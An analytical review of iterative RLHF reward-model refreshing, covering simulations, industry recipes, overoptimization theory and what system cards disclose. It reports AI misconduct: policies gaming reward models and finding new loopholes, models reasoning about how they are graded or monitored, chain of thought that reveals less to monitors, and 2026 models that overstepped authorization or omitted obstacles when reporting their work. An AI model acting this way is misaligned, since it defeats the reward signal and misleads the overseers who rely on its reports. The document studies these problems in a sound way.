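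The same study offers a cheaper way to isolate a reward model update, which needs no training run. A developer samples about 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with both the old and the new reward model. The predicted change in some feature f of the answers, such as length, is

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

where Δr is the change in an answer's score, the covariance is taken among answers to the same prompt x, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. If longer answers gain more from the new scores than shorter answers to the same prompt, training will make the answers longer. For the three replacements, the formula explained 66% of the change in length and formatting, with κ fixed in advance from other runs. Since it changes nothing but the reward model, a company could use it to separate the update's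 effect on style from the effect of new prompts or supervised data.

Judging quality this way is riskier. For a separate set of artificial edits to the reward model, Wang and colleagues used the same formula to forecast which would most reduce the gap between reward and gold reward. The forecasts' rank correlation with the actual results was 0.94 between steps 20 and 30, but −0.77 between steps 160 and 200. A short comparison of a frozen and a refreshed reward model could also give the wrong ranking, which is a good reason to run the experiment for several full rounds.

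*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an earlier study, had a frozen arm but few human judgments. It compares ordinary PPO with a method for keeping the reward model reliable on the new kinds of answers that PPO produces. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged answers to 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Because human judgments were expensive, the study relied mostly on GPT-4. By the formula above, 100 independent comparisons give 80% power only if the true win rate is about 64% or higher, so the human evaluation could detect a large improvement but would probably miss a typical gain from one of Meta's rounds.

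### Separating the rounds from their data

A company can also ask whether a model has to go through every round or only needs the data that the rounds produced. *ABot-ER* (2026) tests this directly on an embodied reasoning model, which interprets scenes and plans actions for robots. The model learns from example answers without a reward model, so the result is not evidence for or against refreshing one.

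The developers improved their training data over six rounds by looking for the model's weaknesses and adding or correcting examples. They then compared a model that had gone through all six rounds of post-training with one that started from the same checkpoint but trained only on the final data. The six-round model received five times as much post-training and averaged 60.09 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 60.00 for the other model.

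The averages combine mixed results. The single-pass model was slightly better at answering questions about scenes (64.44 against 63.98) and clearly better at writing a complete plan in one go (66.34 against 63.52). It was worse on two tests where the model acts step by step (25.00 against 30.00 and 48.67 against 51.67). The 5-point gap is only 15 of 300 episodes, and it could be chance because the comparison has only one model on each side.

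The rounds produced the final data, so the comparison shows only that a new model could get most of the benefit without repeating them. An RLHF team could run the same test by training a new policy from the beginning with the last round's reward model and preference comparisons, then comparing it with the policy that went through every round. Anthropic's weekly restarts came close to this by design. If the two policies were equally good, the rounds' benefit would come from the preference comparisons they produced. The team would still need the frozen arm to find out whether those comparisons had to include the newest policy's answers.

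## Does refreshing remove overoptimization or only delay it?

A company can't measure how far its reward model has drifted from what people want, because it never observes their true preferences. A simulation can, because a gold model stands in for those preferences, both labeling the comparisons and grading every answer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi) simulated four rounds this way. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear. Later experiments on larger models, and most of the theory, also suggest that refreshing the reward model delays overoptimization without ending it.

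### Four rounds with a known answer

Wolf and colleagues copied the set-up of Gao and colleagues on a smaller scale. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. All the prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. Each round had five steps:

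1. The previous round's policy (in round one, the supervised model) writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. The team assembles a training set from the comparisons collected so far.
3. It trains a new reward model, always from the same small language model.
4. It decides whether to use only the newest reward model or to combine it with earlier ones.
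5. It chooses a starting point for the policy and trains it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. Every 300 steps, the team scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. It ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four because compute was limited.

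The team tried several options for steps 2, 4 and 5. For the training set, it tried the newest comparisons alone, all comparisons pooled, and equal samples from every round, which kept the set the same size. For the reward, it tried the newest reward model, the average or lowest score across all rounds' reward models, and a single model with their averaged parameters. For the starting policy, it tried the supervised model, the latest policy, and a blend of the last round's initial and final parameters.

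### What the refreshes changed

With pooled comparisons and a restart from the supervised model, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed in every round. The policy also earned more gold reward at a given KL divergence. The gains shrank as the gap narrowed, and most configurations improved little after the third round. This supports a weak form of Meta's hypothesis about Llama 2, because the updates reduced the divergence between the reward model's score and the gold reward but did not prevent it.

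The difference was clearest under heavy training. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the round-one policy's gold reward collapsed below zero. By round four, gold reward stayed above zero at high divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had trained on.

Part of the improvement came from having more data. A pooled reward model had only 1,000 comparisons in round one, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues had found, and 4,000 by round four, so extra comparisons of any kind would probably have helped. But a round-four reward model trained on just the newest 1,000 comparisons also held up much better than the round-one model. Both had the same number of labels, and the main difference was which policy had written the answers. This is the study's best evidence that recent answers help beyond adding data, although this configuration had only four seeds.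 Sampling equally from all four rounds, with eight seeds, did slightly better.

Pooling all the data did best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The team did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the supervised model's answers, which would have shown how much of pooling's advantage came from the amount of data alone.

Combining reward models helped less. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score worked much better and came close to the pooled-data result by round four. But both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

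Restarting from the supervised model was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's narrowing range of answers, which left little to improve in later rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady average gains, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

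When the policy restarts from the supervised model, the reward model must guide it all the way to its final state. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) found in simple simulated tasks that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train another from scratch. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's answers seems most at risk of this, because it may score the ordinary answers from early in training inaccurately. Pooling keeps those answers in the training set. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which alternates policy and reward model updates over two rounds, also mixes older data with newer comparisons, on the hypothesis that the older data prevents forgetting.

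### The same choices in industry

Companies made similar choices before this simulation existed. "Unclear" in the table marks a choice that the public description leaves open to interpretation.

| Recipe | Comparisons kept | Reward model used | Starting point for each new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting in the simulation (Wolf and colleagues) | All rounds | Newest | Supervised model |
| Anthropic, 2022 | All rounds | Newest, retrained from scratch | Context-distilled model |
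| Llama 2 | Batches accumulate, plus public data | Newest helpfulness and safety models | Base model, fine-tuned on earlier versions' answers |
| Llama 3 | All rounds for the reward model, mainly the latest for DPO | Newest, with some averaging across experiments | Unclear |
| InternLM2 | Patches and new labels, apparently added to the original pairs | One model, updated after each round | Unclear |
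| MiniMax-M1 | Not stated | One model, recalibrated during training | Training continues |
| Kimi K2 | Unclear whether old preference data stays in use | One critic, updated continuously | Training continues |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | All rounds | Newest pointwise and pairwise models | Apparently the Llama 70B model, fine-tuned again |

Tülu 3 and the Nemotron recipes never faced these choices, because they do not retrain a reward model from round to round.

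Anthropic's recipe is nearly identical to the best one in the simulation. Llama 2's restart was less complete, because a flaw could carry over through the sampled answers even though the parameters were new. The simulation did not include this kind of carryover.

The poor results for continued policies don't necessarily apply to MiniMax-M1 or Kimi K2. In the simulation, the policy trained for 6,000 steps before its first refresh, and by then it was already overoptimized. MiniMax and Moonshot made their corrections during training, so both may have acted before their policies reached that point.

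### Do the results carry over to large models?

Policy size may affect overoptimization less than one would expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better. In Google DeepMind's simulation with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, periodically retraining the reward model also beat training it once.

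Still, the 410-million-parameter policy is about 170 times smaller than the largest Llama 2-Chat model, a much bigger gap than the fivefold one that Gao and colleagues tested. The simulated reward models were also smaller than the policy, whereas Meta and the InternLM2 team used reward models about as large as their policies, and larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. The simulated reward models also had far less data, with 1,000 comparisons a round against a quarter of a million in Llama 2's last weekly batch. Having smaller reward models and less data makes the first round look worse than it would in industry, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a company gains from its first few refreshes.

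The simulated preferences never change, so old comparisons stay valid. But Meta's chatbot reward models lost accuracy from one batch to the next, possibly because annotators or guidelines had changed. A company's refresh has to account for changes in annotation as well as in the policy, and the simulation covers only policy changes.

The gold model is also a learned reward model, so at a divergence of several hundred, the policy may write answers that the gold model misjudges too. People might therefore find more overoptimization than the curves show.

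These differences affect the size of the benefit more than the ranking of the choices. Pooling and restarting probably remain good defaults at scale, but a plateau after three rounds may occur only with small models and few labels.

### Why a refresh buys time

The calculation that Gao and colleagues offered in support of refreshing also suggests a delay. In their formula, gold reward after training to a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) is d(α − β log d). Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k rounds of d/k each, and every refresh makes the reward model as good around the current policy as the original was around the starting one. Adding up the rounds gives

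$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Refreshing adds βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd, so the formula also predicts diminishing gains. The peak remains, but at k times the original d. In the earlier made-up example, where α/β is 2, using four rounds moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 118.

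The gain from refreshing depends on β, the term for errors that grow with distance from the starting policy. In this calculation, refreshing doesn't change α, which Gao and colleagues connect with ordinary noise in the reward model's scores. Training rewards some of that noise even close to the starting policy.

The calculation also assumes that each round starts where the last one ended and that the refresh fully restores the reward model. In the simulation, policies that continued from the previous round did not recover, because they had already passed their peak gold reward. A developer who wants to keep the same policy through several rounds should therefore refresh the reward model before the gold reward starts to fall, but that point can't be identified from the reward model's own score.

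To remove overoptimization, refreshing would have to reach a point where further refreshing changes nothing. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if it comes out the same when retrained on the answers of a policy optimized against it. Repeated retraining converges to such a model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks the second condition, because a small change in scores can make a very different answer the best one, so convergence is not guaranteed. In every round of the simulation, the distribution of the reward model's scores moved away from the gold model's once the policy had left the range of the latest comparisons, though it moved fastest in round one.

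A developer can't avoid this by collecting a huge number of comparisons at the start. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a bound on how far a policy trained on fixed data can fall short of the best one. The bound is proportional to the square root of C/n, where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly they cover the best policy's answers. If C is 100 times larger, keeping the same bound takes 100 times as many comparisons. The team measured a KL divergence of 456 between two chat models from the same family, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B, which suggests that C could be enormous in practice. The bound describes the worst case, so real policies may do much better.

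The alternative to refreshing is to use the old comparisons more carefully. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a way to correct for the shift in the model's answers during training without new samples or labels. This correction can't supply judgments about kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

Even after a reward function is successfully repaired, training on it for too long can make a policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests corrected reward functions on simulated traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and pandemic response. New policies trained on them came close to the best possible performance, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. A company that refreshes its reward model and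 then doubles the length of its PPO run may face the same problem.

### Does the policy find new errors as fast as old ones go?

The most direct test is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), from the health technology company Sword Health. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counseling patients, using a reward model that had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. They estimated true quality with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations. The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended near 3.4. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

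In another run, the team listed 20 habits of this kind that the reward model seemed to encourage and built about 15,000 new comparisons. Each comparison paired a high-scoring answer that had none of the habits with an answer to the same prompt that had at least one. The team then retrained the reward model on the original data plus these comparisons. The new policy's MindEval score rose and then fell again as its reward kept climbing, and most of the habits it developed were new.

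That result favors the view that policies find new errors as old ones disappear, but it comes from one retraining on one task. A language model identified the habits and the old reward model decided which answers were good, with no human judging the new pairs, so the new data could not correct errors that neither model detected. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Wolf and colleagues had the gold model label the latest policy's outputs, which covered unknown errors as well as known ones. This may be why their rounds kept helping. If so, targeted fixes like InternLM2's patches would need to be combined with broader comparisons.

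Broad comparisons are no guarantee against overfitting either. Meta's V12 overfitted a reward model that the company had probably just retrained on user traffic.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of recent answers and proposed a penalty for any new habit that the reward model appeared to favor. A smaller model then checked every answer and subtracted 0.5 points for each penalized habit. The resulting policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 for a policy trained with the reward model alone. This method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, and checking every answer takes extra computation.

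*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an analogous case in which developers patched simulated rules over 100 rounds as a model found loopholes. The model's best scores came early, but loopholes kept accumulating to the end, and many patches blocked the wording of an exploit without closing the underlying gap. Written rules are easier to get around than a reward model trained on thousands of examples, so loopholes may accumulate at a different pace in RLHF.

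Old errors can also survive several refreshes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did, so the reward model learned to favor the word. Under PPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

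The team then ran five rounds with pooled comparisons and restarts, much like Anthropic's recipe. Use of the word grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and the increase was mostly suppressed only in the fifth. Answer quality, measured by win rate, also improved more slowly.

The delay arose because the refreshed comparisons rarely contrasted answers with and without "AI". The latest policy used the word in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it, and GPT-4.1's choice between them gave no information about it. The new pairs only diluted the old ones. A developer can avoid this by comparing answers from different policies, as Anthropic did with snapshots from several stages and InternLM2 did with early and late answers. Hahm and colleagues built the bias into their model on purpose, and it is an open question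 whether normal training produces such a strong link between a flaw and quality.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refreshing can even strengthen errors. They treat the rounds as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model is then fitted to its answers. A policy that took this refitting into account would maximize

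$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar{g},\, I(x, y) \rangle$$

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if answer y had slightly more weight in its training data, and ḡ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average reward. The second term therefore measures how writing an answer now would affect later rewards. In their analysis, it discounts answers that the reward model currently overrates. PPO drops this term and trains the policy toward the overrated answers, and retraining the reward model on those answers can then reinforce its errors.

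They report that adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented this collapse in an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. The basic theory also refits the reward model only to the current policy's answers, whereas Anthropic and Meta kept their old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues used reward models a hundred times smaller than the gold model, and their policies still improved in every round when they pooled the comparisons and restarted from the supervised model.

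## What do the reports leave out?

Theory and simulation can suggest when refreshing the reward model is likely to help. Judging whether it helped a particular model requires figures that companies collect in every round but seldom publish. The table shows which of nine such figures appear in seven reports: Anthropic's 2022 paper, Llama 2, Llama 3, InternLM2, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and *CharacterFlywheel*.

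| Item | Stated | Stated in part |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds and their dates | *CharacterFlywheel* | Anthropic: "roughly weekly" for about five weeks. Llama 2, Llama 3 and InternLM2: the number only |
| Comparisons added per round | Llama 2, by weekly batch | Anthropic: one total for all online data. InternLM2: "thousands" over three rounds |
| Reward model accuracy on the newest policy's answers | *CharacterFlywheel*, for four dated batches | Anthropic and Llama 2: pooled test sets |
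| KL divergence reached | None | Anthropic: typically below 100 |
| Human win rate per round | *CharacterFlywheel*, for V2 to V7 | Anthropic: Elo scores, but not by week |
| Failed or discarded rounds | *CharacterFlywheel*, for V12 | Llama 2: the rhymes that V3 lost |
| Rule for stopping | None for the whole sequence | Llama 2: held-out prompts to end each PPO run. *CharacterFlywheel*: a ceiling on each version's predicted gain |
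| Annotator turnover | None | Anthropic: the pool changed. Llama 2: the pool grew |
| Cost | None for a full round | Llama 2: hours per PPO run. MiniMax-M1: three weeks of reinforcement learning |

Llama 3 appears only once, although Meta ran six rounds, and Kimi K2 doesn't appear at all. Moonshot updated its critic continuously, so several items have no direct equivalent, but it could still have reported the critic's accuracy at a few points in training.

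### What the missing figures would show

With dates, readers can work out how old a reward model was when a policy trained against it. They can guess which reward model V12 exploited only because Meta gives dates. Even Meta's dates are imprecise, because it writes in the introduction of *CharacterFlywheel* that work on the fifteen versions ran until September 2025, months after it released V15.

Comparison counts per round show how much a refresh could have changed. If a company adds equal batches and pools them all, the newest batch is half of the training data in the second round but only a fifteenth in the fifteenth, so later refreshes have less influence unless the company weights recent data more heavily. Llama 2's last three batches, roughly one version's worth, held 45% of its comparisons, so the newest policy could have supplied anything up to about that share. A count by model would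 give the actual share.

Accuracy is hard to read without a second figure, the rate at which people agree with one another. If two people judging the same pairs agree a share *a* of the time, then the best possible reward model predicts one person's choice with accuracy *c*, where

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If annotators are interchangeable, the rate at which they agree limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. This ceiling is lowest if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if every pair is equally contentious. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed 66.9% of the time, so the ceiling was between 67% and 79%. Their larger reward model scored 66.5%, which could be almost at the ceiling or 12 points below it. Telling which would take several judgments per pair. If a company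 published accuracy and agreement for each new batch, readers could tell whether low accuracy came from an outdated reward model or a batch that was hard to judge.

With the KL divergence, readers could place a policy on Gao and colleagues' curve, where gold reward rises, peaks and falls. They would also need the length of the answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A total of 100 is about 0.8 per token for a 128-token answer, Anthropic's usual cap, and 0.005 per token for a 20,000-token answer, the length that MiniMax-M1 reached on hard problems. Outsiders can estimate the divergence if a company releases the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, but they can't do so for most of the newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba that month, and customers can't download any of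 them.

A human win rate for each round would show when the gains faded, and whether the reward model predicted larger gains than people's judgments showed. But these win rates are misleading if a company leaves out the rounds that went badly. If a company's rounds have no effect, and it tests each new version against the last with 1,000 human comparisons, about half of the versions will still score above 50% by chance. If the company publishes only those, their average win rate will be about 51.3%, which is as large as some of the gains Meta reported before its launch. This bias is less of a worry for Meta, which numbered its versions without gaps and published V12's loss, than for any report that describes only the final model.

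A stopping rule also matters, because a company that keeps running rounds until one version looks good has chosen that version partly by luck. If the company set the rule in advance, readers could tell whether the rounds ended because the gains had stopped, the money had run out or the product was due.

Turnover among annotators could explain why Meta's reward models predicted one month's choices so much better than the next month's. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta also says that the questions it asked annotators changed during development. It would help a good deal to know what share of each batch's comparisons came from people who had also worked on the previous batch. If accuracy fell just as sharply on the returning annotators' choices, turnover would not be the explanation.

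Whether refreshing the reward model is worthwhile depends on cost, and the price of labels matters more than the cost of computing. At hypothetical prices of 50 cents and $5 per comparison, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $700,000 and $7 million, respectively. At the higher price, a larger reward model or a commercial judge might be a better purchase.

### Reward models in the 2026 system cards

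The newest commercial models come with system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and, more briefly, its training. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with its flagship model in September. The card's section on data and training attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning but doesn't mention a reward model, human comparisons or retraining.

This omission does not show that OpenAI had no reward model or never updated one. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits some of Astra's better behavior to its "grading during reinforcement learning", so something graded the answers. It could have been a program, a language model with written instructions, a reward model trained on human choices, or all three, and OpenAI could have updated any of these every week or never.

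Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, which makes its written reasoning less useful for catching misbehavior. In the card, OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct pressures from grading the chain of thought, which would rule out one possible cause. OpenAI could have said just as briefly whether a learned reward model scored the final answers and whether anyone retrained it during the run.

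OpenAI's descriptions of its training data have also become less specific. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI listed material that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data, and it repeated the sentence for GPT-5.6. In the matching section for Astra, it refers only to "diverse datasets". OpenAI may well still use human trainers. Even the older sentence left unclear whether trainers wrote example answers, chose between two answers or did both.

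OpenAI discloses more about how it looks for exploitation. According to the Astra card, training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and monitors cover all of Astra's traffic that uses tools, including training runs. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to label the results. Reward hacking was among the behaviors flagged less often for Astra. OpenAI also measured how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. The rate rose slightly over training and varied by dataset.

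All of these checks examine the policy, whereas a refresh examines the reward model by asking people whether the answers it now scores highly are good. A policy can pass the checks even when the reward model is flawed, because flattery and slightly excessive length don't break a rule that a monitor would flag. The checks also depend partly on what the policy writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's.

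OpenAI corrects one bias of this kind in an evaluation, HealthBench Professional, which tests medical answers and can reward length. The company subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This doesn't show whether the reward used in training had a similar correction. MiniMax had to recalibrate its reward model to correct the same bias.

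Discarded versions sometimes become public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI was more candid than most developers have been about a failed version, but the account leaves out what caused these problems. Meta's account of V12 at least includes the reward model scores that had made that version look good.

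The replacement arrived in November with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the card's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Users often prefer a report that sounds finished, so a grader could encourage this flaw by mistake. The flaw could equally come from new training data, and comparing finished models can't separate the two causes.

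Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a similar summary, which includes some unflattering results. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the new model gave harmless responses slightly less often in single-turn tests, and it did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. These results serve the same purpose as the side-effect measurements Gnani.AI made after each of its rounds, but they apply to a release, and many rounds may lie between two releases. A company wouldn't normally describe its reward training in an executive summary, so the summary is no evidence on whether Anthropic still replaces its preference models weekly, as it did in 2022.

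### An outside measure of disclosure

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best outside evidence of how much Google, Meta and the other developers disclose. It grades 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture.

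The summary has no separate score for post-training, so it is only indirect evidence about reward model updates. Still, a company that won't disclose a model's size is unlikely to report how many comparisons went into the fourth update. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes, among its example indicators, whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor. Those wages would help fill in the cost row of the table.

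The 17-point drop overstates the change in companies' behavior because Stanford's team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier, and the team had to assemble the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral itself from public material. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

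Releasing a model's weights doesn't ensure that its developer discloses how it was trained. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than those of closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Reward updates can also go undisclosed. Anyone can download MiniMax-M1, for example, but nobody outside the company knows how often MiniMax recalibrated its reward model. IBM, which sells to businesses, scored 95. The index's four business-focused developers scored far higher than the rest on disclosing how they build their models, possibly because their customers ask for documentation.

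### Why companies hold the figures back

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for leaving out details. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the training method or how it built the dataset, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. A developer that has spent millions of dollars learning which comparisons to buy has an interest in keeping that knowledge from rivals.

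Annotation contracts may also explain some of the omissions. Meta's chatbot team relied partly on outside data vendors, which have their own reasons to keep prices and staffing private. This is a guess about what such contracts contain, and it would explain missing figures on wages and turnover much better than missing win rates.

Third, ablations are expensive. A frozen arm that runs through every round can nearly double the training bill, and human evaluation is slow, as Touvron and colleagues complained. Even Wolf and colleagues, with their very small policy, ran short of computing power for one setting. These limits are a good excuse for omitting the controlled experiment, but not for omitting most of the table. A company already has its dates, label counts and invoices, and its training software can log the KL divergence as it computes the penalty. Only accuracy on the newest answers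 might need extra work, and Meta just had to rerun old reward models on saved comparisons to produce its four-by-four table.

Others want more disclosure in general. The Stanford team says it measures transparency in order to increase it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed transparency measures as a common-sense part of regulation, and California and the European Union have passed laws that require openness about the risks of frontier models. These demands mostly concern risk, and a company could meet them without publishing any figures from a training round.

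Meta's own researchers come closer to the narrower argument, that totals and averages for each round would reveal little. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they complain that the development of conversational AI "remains largely opaque", and they publish their release dates, win rates and reward model accuracies despite Meta's strong commercial reasons to withhold them. The paper came out in March 2026, about a year after V15, when the recipe was already old and three of the researchers had moved to OpenAI or xAI. Rivals can learn far more by hiring the staff than from a table of win rates, so secrecy mainly keeps the figures from everyone else.

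The argument for publishing is strongest for win rates, because a rival who learns that version six beat version five 51.3% of the time learns nothing about how to build version six. It is weaker for label counts and costs, which reveal a budget, though a year's delay would remove most of their value to a rival. It is weakest for failures, which would help competitors most. For example, Meta's warning that models of users' thumbs-up and replies are unsuitable for direct optimization could save a competitor a month and a bad release. But failures are also what outsiders most need to judge whether refreshing the reward model works.
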